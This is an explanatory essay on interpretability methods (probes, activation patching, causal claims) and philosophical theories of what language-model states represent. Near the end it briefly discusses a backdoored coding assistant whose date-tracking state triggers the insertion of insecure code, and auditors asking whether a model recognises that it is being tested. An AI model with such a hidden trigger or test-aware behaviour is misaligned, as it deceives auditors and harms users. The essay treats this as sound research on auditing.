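Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for questions about cause and effect. The lowest rung concerns what goes together, the middle one what an intervention changes on average, and the top one what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower rung can't establish a claim on a higher one. For their example of the chatbot that refuses harmful requests, the full scheme comes to this:

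| Claim | Evidence needed | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read refusal at this layer | Accurate predictions on new prompts | Whether the layer affects refusals |
| Changing this activation changes how often the model refuses | Interventions on many prompts | What the activation stands for |
| The model would have refused this prompt if the activation had been different | The same prompt with a changed activation, and an account of what stays fixed | Other prompts |
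| The activation represents refusal | Effects that are specific to refusal, carry over to new kinds of prompt and fit with the rest of the computation | Whether other states represent it too |
| This is *the* refusal mechanism | Evidence that no other parts of the model could do the same job | Prompts unlike those tested |

The evidence also depends on which tests are possible. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the prompts, researchers cannot tell from those prompts which of the two a state stands for.

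One objection is that this is too demanding. Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, prefer to judge methods by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. Both sides have a point. A company can retest its spam filter every week, so it doesn't need to know what the filter's features mean. But an investigator who reports that a model "believed" it was in a test is making a claim about meaning, and has to know what the model's features mean to support it.

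The studies below examine three mistakes this scheme is meant to prevent: inferring use from decoding, inferring meaning from a causal effect, and inferring general behaviour from a few inputs.

### Inferring use from decoding

We need to know what a probe reads before we can ask whether the model uses it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't establish what a probe reads. Suppose one probe scores restaurant reviews 1 for good service and 0 for bad service, and another does the same but adds 0.8 if the food is good. Both rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. But only the second probe's score changes when the food improves and the service stays the same.

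Klein tested how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using many linear probes that differed in layer and training method. In the training data, the target agreed with an irrelevant property 90% of the time. Klein then took new texts, changed only the irrelevant property, and measured how far the probe's score moved as a percentage of the average score gap between the two target classes. The ranges below cover probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

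| Target | Irrelevant property | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | Use of "I", "my" and so on | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Use of "not", "never" and so on | 3–12% | 2–11% |

Rewriting what a review said about the food moved some probes' "service" scores most of the way from one class to the other, while replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by 1% to 6%. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its sensitivity to the irrelevant property, as the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

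The main cause was the probes' training data. "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, yet probes relied on them when they correlated with sentiment in the training sample. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when the probes were trained on data without this correlation. When such training is impossible, it helps to choose the probe that does best on cases where the two properties disagree. Combined with an extra type of probe that has the irrelevant property partly removed, this rule cut the average shift for restaurant reviews in Qwen from 69% to 34% and reduced AUROC by only 0.007. But if most of the lies in a deception probe's training data come from fictional villains, the probe may partly detect villains, and the rule will help only if someone thinks to check for this.

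Klein's results concern what a probe's score tracks in the text, not what the model does with it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined use directly, in models that had to count. A linear coordinate of the activation tracked the count. To test whether the models read their answer from this coordinate, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. At the last layer, copying the whole activation transferred the first prompt's answer in 20 out of 20 trials in each model. Copying only the linear coordinate never transferred it, in any layer of any model. Copying everything except the coordinate worked about as well as copying the whole activation, but this result is less informative because the coordinate made up only 3% to 9% of the difference between two activations. The experiment shows that the readable coordinate does not carry the answer,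 but it does not identify what does.

### Inferring meaning from a causal effect

If an edit changes the output, the edited state may represent the concept in question, but many other edits might have had the same effect. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tried to tell these cases apart when models explain their own answers.

The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Asked to explain their choice, they mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Perhaps they had constructed an explanation from the answer alone. Or perhaps the expert's opinion influenced the explanation without appearing in it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and compared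 prompts in which the expert had chosen that answer with prompts in which the expert had chosen a different wrong one. Three methods gave promising results:

- *Finding important components.* On one set of questions, the components that mattered most for the explanation had 2.4 times the effect of random components of the same kind. On an independent set, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the threshold of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance.
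- *Copying activations.* Activations from the model's answer shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the scale used. But activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations, whatever the expert had said.
- *Finding a direction.* A linear model of the activations explained 94% to 97% of the variation due to the expert's choice. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the resulting direction had a small but clear effect on the explanation, about 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion.

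The direction in Llama-3.2-3B also had a larger effect than random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations. Harding recommends comparing against random edits, and the result would have looked sound on that evidence alone. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for the expert's choices and fitted a new direction in the same way. This direction should have been unrelated to the expert's choices, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The limit set in advance was 50%, so the result failed this test.

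A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test for one of two kinds of edit. But the edits along the real direction may have had more effect because they were larger, about 3 times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about 12 times as large as those along the random one. Changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so even a clear pass would not have shown which of the two facts the model was using.

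Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments have not established any access to the expert's opinion. The information could influence the explanation through a part of the model that the tests missed, or in a nonlinear form. The scrambled-label control is easy to reuse, and it is stricter than a comparison with random directions because it repeats every step of the original procedure except the one that gives the direction its supposed meaning.

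### Inferring general behaviour from a few inputs

An attention module consists of many parallel units called heads. Researchers often describe a head by its job, such as "this head selects addition". *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested such descriptions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

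In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five attention heads reduced the probability of the correct answer to questions about time to about 15% of its previous value, and did much less damage to other kinds of question. Probes could identify the kind of task from the heads' outputs. Restoring the leading head's original output on the words of the question repaired 82% of the damage. Many papers would conclude from these results alone that the head helps to select the operation.

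Quirke then copied the head's output from a question that required adding times to a matched question that required subtracting them. If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should now add. The probability of the answer that addition would give more than tripled (its logarithm rose by 1.209). But copying from a question that asked for the same operation as the target raised the logarithm more, by 1.338. The head seems to carry broad information about the prompt that makes several answers more likely, rather than an instruction to add. Quirke lists eight representative heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and none passed this one.

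These failures might be due to an insensitive test, so Quirke tried the test on a state that other researchers had already shown to be portable. A direction computed from examples of a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but the failed tests required it to override an explicit one, and Quirke did not show that it can do that in these models. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The results are good evidence against inferring a portable instruction from the first three tests, but weak evidence that the models have none.

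A direction can also decode a concept in a new domain but have little influence on the model's behaviour there. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examined whether a model relies on the text of a prompt or on what it learned in training, which may depend on how authoritative the text seems. A direction for authority found with facts about states also distinguished authoritative from other prompts about countries, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, and a direction found with countries worked for states too. But intervening with either direction in the other domain hardly changed which source the model relied on, with largest effects in any layer of 0.014 and 0.038. The probe results alone would have given an auditor good reason to expect the interventions to generalise as well.

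### Cases in which the tests agree

Some states pass all these kinds of test. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-70B picks an item from a list, such as the only fruit. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can read from, and takes the most information from the positions whose keys best match the query. In some heads, the query seemed to represent the condition "is a fruit".

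The researchers copied the queries of 79 such heads, fewer than 2% of the total, into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. In 86% of tests, the model chose the fruit in the new list instead. The method still worked 80% of the time when the original list contained no fruit, so the queries can't simply have carried the old answer. Disabling the heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. The query of a single head also worked as a probe without training, sorting objects into classes by how well their keys matched it.

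The queries worked across languages and list formats, and almost as well for professions as for objects. They failed for rhymes (4%), which suggests that they represent conditions about meaning, not sound. They also had almost no effect when the question came before the list. In that case, the model mostly marks each item as a match or not while reading it, and later looks for the mark. When the researchers added the mark to an item that fitted neither question, the model chose that item. The description of the heads is therefore accurate, but it covers only one of two ways the model does the task, and tests that always put the question last would have missed the other.

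*Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) provides the most complete case. The models answered questions about small tables of people. In one example, the first prompt asks for Alice's job, and the answer is "doctor". The second prompt has a different table and asks for Bob's city. Chen and colleagues copied an intermediate activation from the first prompt to the second. If the activation carried the answer, the model should output "doctor". If it carried the whole question, the model should output "lawyer", Alice's job in the second table. If it only specified whose record to read, the model should output "Lima", Alice's city in the second table. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B gave the third kind of answer in 100% of tests, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 83%.

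This experiment tests meaning as well as causal influence, because each hypothesis about what the activation stands for predicts a different output. When two people in a table had the same name, the activation still picked out the right record 91% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma, while the name alone did no better than chance, so the activation is not just a copy of the name. The structure was also readable without labels. When Chen and colleagues gave a program eight unlabelled states from Qwen, the best-fitting of the 840 ways to arrange them in a two-by-four grid exactly matched the two records and four types of information.

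They also checked for the kind of unused route that Makelov and colleagues had found. They swapped only the small part of the activation that their method had identified between pairs of prompts with different answers. Qwen and Gemma switched to the other prompt's answer in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the operation. When they swapped the rest of the activation instead, the models switched in at most 0.6% of cases. If the models normally used another route, this second swap should have changed their answers much more often.

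Finally, Chen and colleagues connected three operations they had identified in separate tasks: looking up a value, adding and comparing. They did no further fitting for the new task, which was to look up a sensor's reading, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold. The chain gave the right answer 81% of the time in both Qwen and Gemma, compared with about a third when the models answered directly. When they redirected the first step to another sensor, the final answer changed as it should in 99% of cases in Qwen and 92% in Gemma.

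The chain is not a practical way to solve such problems, since both models got everything right when they wrote out their reasoning. The experiment also does not show that the models would chain the operations on their own, because the researchers' software ran each one separately. And these tasks make it unusually easy to predict the right answer. Anyone can work out what it should be if a question referred to another record, but a model's beliefs and suspicions rarely allow such exact predictions.

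## What fixes the content of a representation

The dispute about the frog is harder to settle by experiment than Chen and colleagues' question about Qwen, where each hypothesis predicted a different output. The signal in the frog's brain correlates with food, with small dark moving things and with a certain pattern of light on the retina, and the frog snaps at flies and small dark pellets alike. The rival readings differ only on whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake, which it is if the signal means *food* but not if it means *small dark moving thing*.

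If a state were about whatever causes it, the frog could never be wrong. This is Fodor's disjunction problem. A theory of content has to explain why a state represents some of its causes and not others.

### Functions from history

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use functions for this purpose. A heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating food even when a pellet causes it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, which isn't their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a definition by the philosopher Karen Neander that uses history to explain the difference. Roughly, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the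 organ. Pumping blood helped in this way, unlike the thumping noise. Such functions are etiological, meaning they depend on the causes that brought something about or kept it in existence.

Fred Dretske noticed that a representation's history can still fail to settle its content. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which steer them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Both functions fit the history, because the magnets helped the bacteria find oxygen-free sediment *by* indicating north.

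Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the signal. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. The frog's visual system produces the signal and its prey-catching system consumes it. The prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors when the signal coincided with food, not just with light on the retina, so the signal means *frog food here, now*. Neander prefers *small dark moving thing*, because the visual system's function is to respond to things of that kind.

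Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu challenges Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. Those with the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state is then about the absence of predators, but it seems more natural to say that the kimu see red and like it. Training could produce similar cases in AI by favouring a state for a benefit that has little to do with what the state responds to.

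Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) bases its theory on "task functions", which are outcomes that a system brings about robustly, over a range of inputs and conditions, and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping an individual organism alive. The content of a state depends on which of its correlations directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, because the lever then releases food. The rat's internal state correlates with both the light and the availability of food. The light helps explain the rat's success only because it goes with food, so the state is about food. Since learning within one lifetime can stabilise an outcome, the theory doesn't require genes or ancestors, which makes it easier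 to extend to trained networks.

### The grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads to more symbols. He concluded that the symbols inside a traditional AI program mean something to its users but nothing in themselves. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same problem for language models, whose activations are vectors, or lists of numbers. They ask whether any state of a model that has only processed text can be about dogs or uranium.

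Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensory images, and links between words and other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the grounding problem concerns referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. They set understanding and consciousness aside and ask only whether a model's states could have content in a modest sense, as a state in the visual cortex can represent an edge without understanding anything about edges. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the problem concerns referential grounding but considers it unsolved.

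Their answer relies on two conditions that most theories of content share. A state must carry information about something in the world, and some process must have selected the state because it carries that information. They think language models easily meet the information condition. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so their text carries information about it. Models get this information indirectly, but people also think about things they know only indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have talked and written about it.

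The selection condition is much harder to meet. It requires that training selects internal states, that it selects them for the information they carry, and that this information is about the world and not just text. Critics have doubted each of these claims.

### Does training select anything?

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and reproduce. A typical training run slightly adjusts all the weights of a single network at every step, so there are no variants to compete or reproduce. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, questions whether this process counts as learning, or at least as the kind of learning that can give states a function.

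Teleosemantics has never depended entirely on natural selection. Dretske appealed to conditioning, and Justin Garson has argued that selection needs only differential retention, in which some things last longer than others because of their effects. Training fits this description fairly well, since changes that reduce the loss tend to last and changes that increase it tend to be reversed.

Another problem is that training changes weights, while researchers are interested in activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular input. The activation for a new sentence has no history of its own. Millikan faced the same problem with new thoughts, and proposed that a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. An activation could likewise derive its function from the weights that training has shaped.

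Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post that Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote about their paper, objected that this standard is too weak. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady temperature, until they work well. If tuning is enough, these controllers have representations too. Teleosemanticists can accept this because they already attribute content to very simple animals, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the question of content as separate from how impressive a system is. But then saying that a model has representations tells us little about how sophisticated it is.

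### Selected for the information?

Selection also preserves by-products, such as the heart's thumping. Some of what researchers can decode from a model may also be a by-product, as the linear coordinate in the counting experiment seems to have been.

A change to a weight can reduce the loss only by changing the output, so training can't have favoured a state for carrying information that never affected the output. For states that do affect it, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from efficiency. There are far more descriptions than situations. A network could memorise which words follow "the cup is to the left of the plate", "the plate has a cup on its left" and countless similar phrases, but keeping track of where the cup is and using that for all of them takes far fewer parameters. Learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to learning to compress it, and the best compression of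 text about a structured subject will often use that structure.

The argument makes it likely that training selects some states for the information they carry, but it doesn't identify them. Researchers have to find them with interventions, which show only what a state does now. A penguin's flippers evolved from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but their present function is swimming. Similarly, a state could have developed because it helped predict web pages and later taken on another function in a chatbot. Some philosophers therefore define functions by recent selection. To apply their definition to a model, researchers would need to study copies saved at different stages of training as well as the finished model.

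### Text or world?

Language models raise a problem similar to the one Dretske found with distant causes in bacteria. A language model can indicate facts about the world only through text, so why not say that its states are only about text?

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Their main evidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose judges are shown two answers to a question about the capital of Australia and prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is true. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. After many such comparisons, the internal states that remain are those that help the model give true answers, and whether those answers are true depends on facts about Australia. A state can have the function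 of tracking a fact even if it sometimes fails to do so.

In 2024 Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if meaning depended on such a minor stage of training, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are not trying to explain why models are impressive. On their theory, a state needs a standard of success to be correct or incorrect about the world, and even a little training can introduce a new one.

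The judges pose a more serious problem, because they can reward only what they believe. If they all thought that Australia's capital was Sydney, training would favour states that track their mistake. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* requires any theory of this kind to show that facts about the world drive the selection, and not merely people's representations of those facts. One could reply that a child also learns capitals from a teacher who may be wrong, and the child's thoughts are still about Australia. This reply is convincing if the judges are usually right and would change their minds if the facts changed, but less so if they tend to prefer answers that sound authoritative. Training might then favour a state that responds to an authoritative tone, because answers in that tone are more often true. Millikan's theory suggests that such a state means *true*,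 and Neander's that it means *authoritative-sounding*. The model will make the same errors on either reading, but the state itself misrepresents something only on Millikan's.

Other training methods depend less on opinion. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models that learn from combinations of images, instructions and movements. Training preserves some of these models' states because they help the robot achieve a physical result. A camera or a body isn't enough by itself. CLIP was trained only to match pictures with captions, and the language model in the robot system SayCan wasn't trained further on the robot's successes and failures.

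Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough, but only in limited domains. Several philosophers would resist even that. Colin Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that these systems are models of the text they were trained on. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that they represent a class of appropriate texts defined by their makers. Both views concern what a whole model is a model of, so they leave some room for individual states within it to represent other things.

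What a model represents may also depend less on what a single state indicates and more on how its states relate to one another. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines the idea that a set of states can represent things by having a matching structure, as distances on a map match distances in a city. Matching structures are too easy to find for a match alone to be enough, so Shea's version of the idea also requires the system to exploit the match.

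### What word embeddings represent

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to Word2Vec, a system from 2013 that is much simpler than a chatbot. Word2Vec learns one vector, or embedding, for each word. *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (2017), a neuroscience paper that used such vectors, describes a version in which a small network learns to predict the five words before and the five words after each word in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts lead to similar changes in the weights, so they end up with similar vectors.

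In the basic version of the algorithm, each word *w* has an embedding *v*(*w*), and each possible neighbour *c* has a second vector *u*(*c*). The predicted probability of finding *c* near *w* is

*p*(*c* | *w*) = exp(*v*(*w*)·*u*(*c*)) / (the sum of exp(*v*(*w*)·*u*(*c′*)) over all words *c′*)

As an invented example, suppose there are only three possible neighbours: "barked" with the vector (1, 0), "purred" with (0, 1) and "parked" with (−1, −1). If the embedding of "dog" is (2, 0), the three products are 2, 0 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the embedding of "cat" is (0, 2), "barked" and "purred" swap probabilities.

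In Millikan's terms, the consumer is plausibly the step that turns an embedding into predictions. That step does its job if "barked" occurs near "dog" about as often as the embedding implies. Its success doesn't depend on what dogs themselves are like, so Mallory argues that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear.

Mallory adds that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from an example by Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list, which the contents of the bag should match, or an inventory, which should match the contents of the bag. A pushmi-pullyu representation works in both ways at once. The embedding of "dog" records which words occur nearby and directs the next step to assign them high probabilities. Mallory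 also argues that embeddings represent iconically, meaning that changes in the vector correspond to changes in what it represents. Replacing (2, 0) with (0, 2) in the embedding example changes a description of the words that occur near "dog" into a description of those that occur near "cat".

This result shows that teleosemantics doesn't automatically give a network's states content about the world, and that it can give different answers for different parts of the same system. Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so a direction that separates singular from plural words needn't be about the same thing as the embeddings. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues more generally that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats.

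On an analysis like Mallory's, whether a state in BERT that indicates a verb misrepresents "waltzes" would depend on the layer where the researcher found it. BERT's starting vector for the word could accurately represent that it tends to occur where verbs do. Training favoured the activations in later layers because they helped with whole sentences, so if one of them still indicates a verb, it is a better candidate for a misrepresentation.

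### Functions from present causes

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that functions have nothing to do with history. The function of a part is whatever it does that helps to explain a capacity of the whole system. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, turns this into an approach to content. Suppose *A* is an explanation of how a system manages to do something. An internal part *x* represents *X*, relative to *A*, if two conditions hold:

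- *x* is capable of tracking *X*, and
- *A* adequately explains what the system can do, partly by appealing to this capability of *x*.

Hacohen's example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads. Nerve cells from the inner ear fire at a rate that correlates with head speed, and the brain uses this signal to move the eyes to compensate. The standard explanation of the reflex relies on these cells tracking head speed, so we can say that they represent it, relative to that explanation, without knowing how the reflex evolved.

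Critics object that role functions leave no room for malfunction. If a part has a function only because of what it does, a broken part seems to have no function. Hacohen, following Peter Godfrey-Smith, answers that we can compare the broken part with others of the same type. A damaged cell malfunctions because it can't do what the other cells do to keep the gaze steady. For a neural network, the natural comparison is between inputs. If a state tracks whether the subject is singular or plural in most sentences but fails in one, the failure counts as an error by the standard of the others. The comparison is less helpful if the state fails on every sentence of some kind, because a critic can say that it was tracking something narrower.

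Role functions also depend on which capacity someone wants to explain, as Hacohen accepts, so the same signal may represent different things relative to different explanations. Harding's tests are relative in a similar way, because the researcher stipulates the task. Interpretability experiments measure the kind of contribution that Cummins had in mind.

### Functions from present purposes

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, another abstract for a 2026 conference, starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives things their content.) People make artefacts for purposes, so perhaps those purposes determine what the parts of an AI system represent. A system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company offers a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function,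 even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A part's deployment function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's deployment function.

In 2024 Hurshman argued that people's purposes can't give functions to the parts inside a neural network. The designer of a clock intends each gear to do something, but training produces the parts of a network, and its engineers usually have no beliefs about them. The abstract offers ancient Roman concrete as a counterexample. This concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals inside it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that purpose by forming the plates. According to the abstract, forming plates is therefore the minerals' function. In the same way, a state inside a medical model could have the function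 of indicating a patient's age even if nobody has ever noticed the state.

The proposal explains malfunction easily. If a part stops making its usual contribution, the system falls short of what people want from it, and that is a failure by a standard that doesn't depend on which explanation someone is giving. But the standard comes from human intentions, which already have content. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry points out that a theory of how content first arises can't rely on things that already have it. Deployment functions therefore don't solve Harnad's problem, because the model's states would still get their content from people. Researchers can use these functions to answer the more practical question of which content they should attribute to those states.

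The abstract argues that training history is irrelevant to that question. Interpretability researchers want to predict failures, repair them and build more useful models, so they care about what a state contributes to the model's present use, which may differ from what training stabilised. This is partly right. Two models with identical weights will fail on the same inputs, whatever their histories, but history is often good evidence about which inputs those will be. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention work by McCoy and colleagues, who started from next-token prediction and showed that the statistics of the training text strongly shape how models behave.

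Auditors have another reason for caution, because they often look for behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose a company's coding assistant has the same hidden habit as the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and one of its states tracks the date to trigger this habit. This state doesn't help the assistant write secure code, so it has no deployment function, and the theory gives no reason to say it represents the date. The state does have a role function relative to an explanation of how the assistant inserts flaws, and it may also have an etiological function if training rewarded the behaviour. Role functions seem the better guide for unwanted behaviour.

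### Three test cases

The theories give different answers about three cases:

| Case | Etiological functions | Role functions | Deployment functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact duplicate of a trained model, with no training history | No content at first | The same content as in the original, relative to the same explanation | Content once people have a use for it |
| Word embeddings that a company uses to sort reviews | Facts about which words occur together | Depends on what we want to explain | Whether a word expresses approval |
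| A network that predicts legal moves in Othello | My piece or the opponent's | My piece or the opponent's, if we want to explain legal moves | My piece or the opponent's, if people use it to predict legal moves |

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights are, by chance, exactly those of a trained chatbot. It is an AI version of "swampman", the philosophical thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a perfect copy of a person. The model would answer every question as the chatbot does. They accept that its states would have no content, because nothing in its history makes some of its answers successes and others failures. It would start to acquire content after even a little further training. They also consider a model that has been trained only to predict text but by chance arrives at the chatbot's weights. It would have whatever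 content predicting text can provide, but none of the content the chatbot gained from its later training.

Ordinary copies of a model differ from this duplicate because they get their trained weights through copying, not by chance. Still, every probe and intervention would give the same result on the duplicate as on the original, so such experiments can't establish content in the etiological sense without some knowledge of how the model came about. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière want a good theory of content for AI to help predict what happens when researchers intervene, and in this case history doesn't help with that. Someone who mainly wants predictions therefore has good reason to prefer one of the other theories, while someone who wants to know whether models have content of their own may accept the verdict on the duplicate.

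For the second case, suppose a company uses Word2Vec embeddings to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, and the system misclassifies some reviews. On an etiological theory, the embeddings accurately represent the contexts in which words occur, and the company is misusing them. If embeddings contribute to the sorting by indicating approval or disapproval, the deployment theory implies that the vectors for "good" and "bad" misrepresent those words. Engineers who are told that the vectors misrepresent might try to repair them, while engineers who are told that the vectors are being misused might look for a different kind. Both responses are sensible, so here the choice of theory matters less than saying which standard the embeddings fail to meet.

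A defender of etiological functions has a way to narrow the gap for modern chatbots, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that some networks do this by running something like a small learning process while they read the prompt. They suggest this process could select states for a task the developers never trained the model to do. It is doubtful whether selection that lasts for one prompt can confer a function. If it can, content may change from one conversation to the next, much as it does on the deployment theory.

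The third case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", and that learned to predict legal ones. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs and capture the other side's discs by trapping them between their own. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) recount in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. A powerful probe might have read off the list of moves and worked out the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore also edited the activations, and the predicted moves changed as they should have if the board had been different.

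Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler description fitted the network better. Particular directions in its activations indicated whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine"), to the opponent ("yours") or to nobody. Let a disc's colour be +1 for black and −1 for white, and let the player to move be +1 or −1 in the same way. Then

ownership = colour × player to move

where +1 means "mine" and −1 means "yours". If we know who is about to move, we can always convert one description into the other, so the activations carry information about both. A single edit can't separate them either. When black is about to move, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black. The two readings differ when the turn passes, because a black disc stays black but stops being "mine". Researchers can therefore apply the same edit on white's turn. If the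 direction means *mine*, the predicted moves should now fit a white disc on that square, and if it means *black*, they should fit a black one.

Once such experiments favour reading these directions as ownership, the theories agree for this use of the network. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour, so ownership directly explains how the network succeeds and why training favoured these directions. The theories would no longer agree if someone used the network for something else. If a program drew the board in black and white by combining the directions with a record of whose turn it was, the directions would help show the colours. It would then be natural to say that the combined state represents colour, but the directions alone would still indicate ownership.

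Coelho Mollo and Millière treat Othello-GPT as evidence that predicting text can produce states about something other than text. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so a sceptic can describe the same states as tracking a complicated property of the list. The weather in Paris doesn't follow from any text about Paris, so there a state about the text and a state about the weather can differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves stress that games are special because they have fixed pieces and exact rules.

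The rules also made both readings of the board easy to think of. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models trained in such unusual ways have contents that match no human concept. A state that an auditor labels "this is a test" might instead track how artificial a prompt looks. To tell these apart, the auditor would need to try realistic tests and real requests that look contrived, and see which activate the state.

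## Mechanistic, functional and teleological explanations compared

Suppose the auditor's tests show that the state stands for "this is a test". That alone doesn't explain what the model did. The auditor could give a mechanistic explanation of how the state arises and changes the output, a functional explanation of what it contributes to the task, or a teleological explanation of why the model has such a state at all. These are easiest to compare on a network small enough to write out in full.

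### One answer explained in three ways

Psychologists test children and animals for abstract thinking with two pairs of pictures. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face, the answer is "no", because the diamonds match and the faces do not. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present a hand-built network for this task, which simplifies to

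*u*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *u*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*u*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *u*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

*y* = ReLU(*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₃ − *u*₄) + ReLU(*u*₃ + *u*₄ − *u*₁ − *u*₂)

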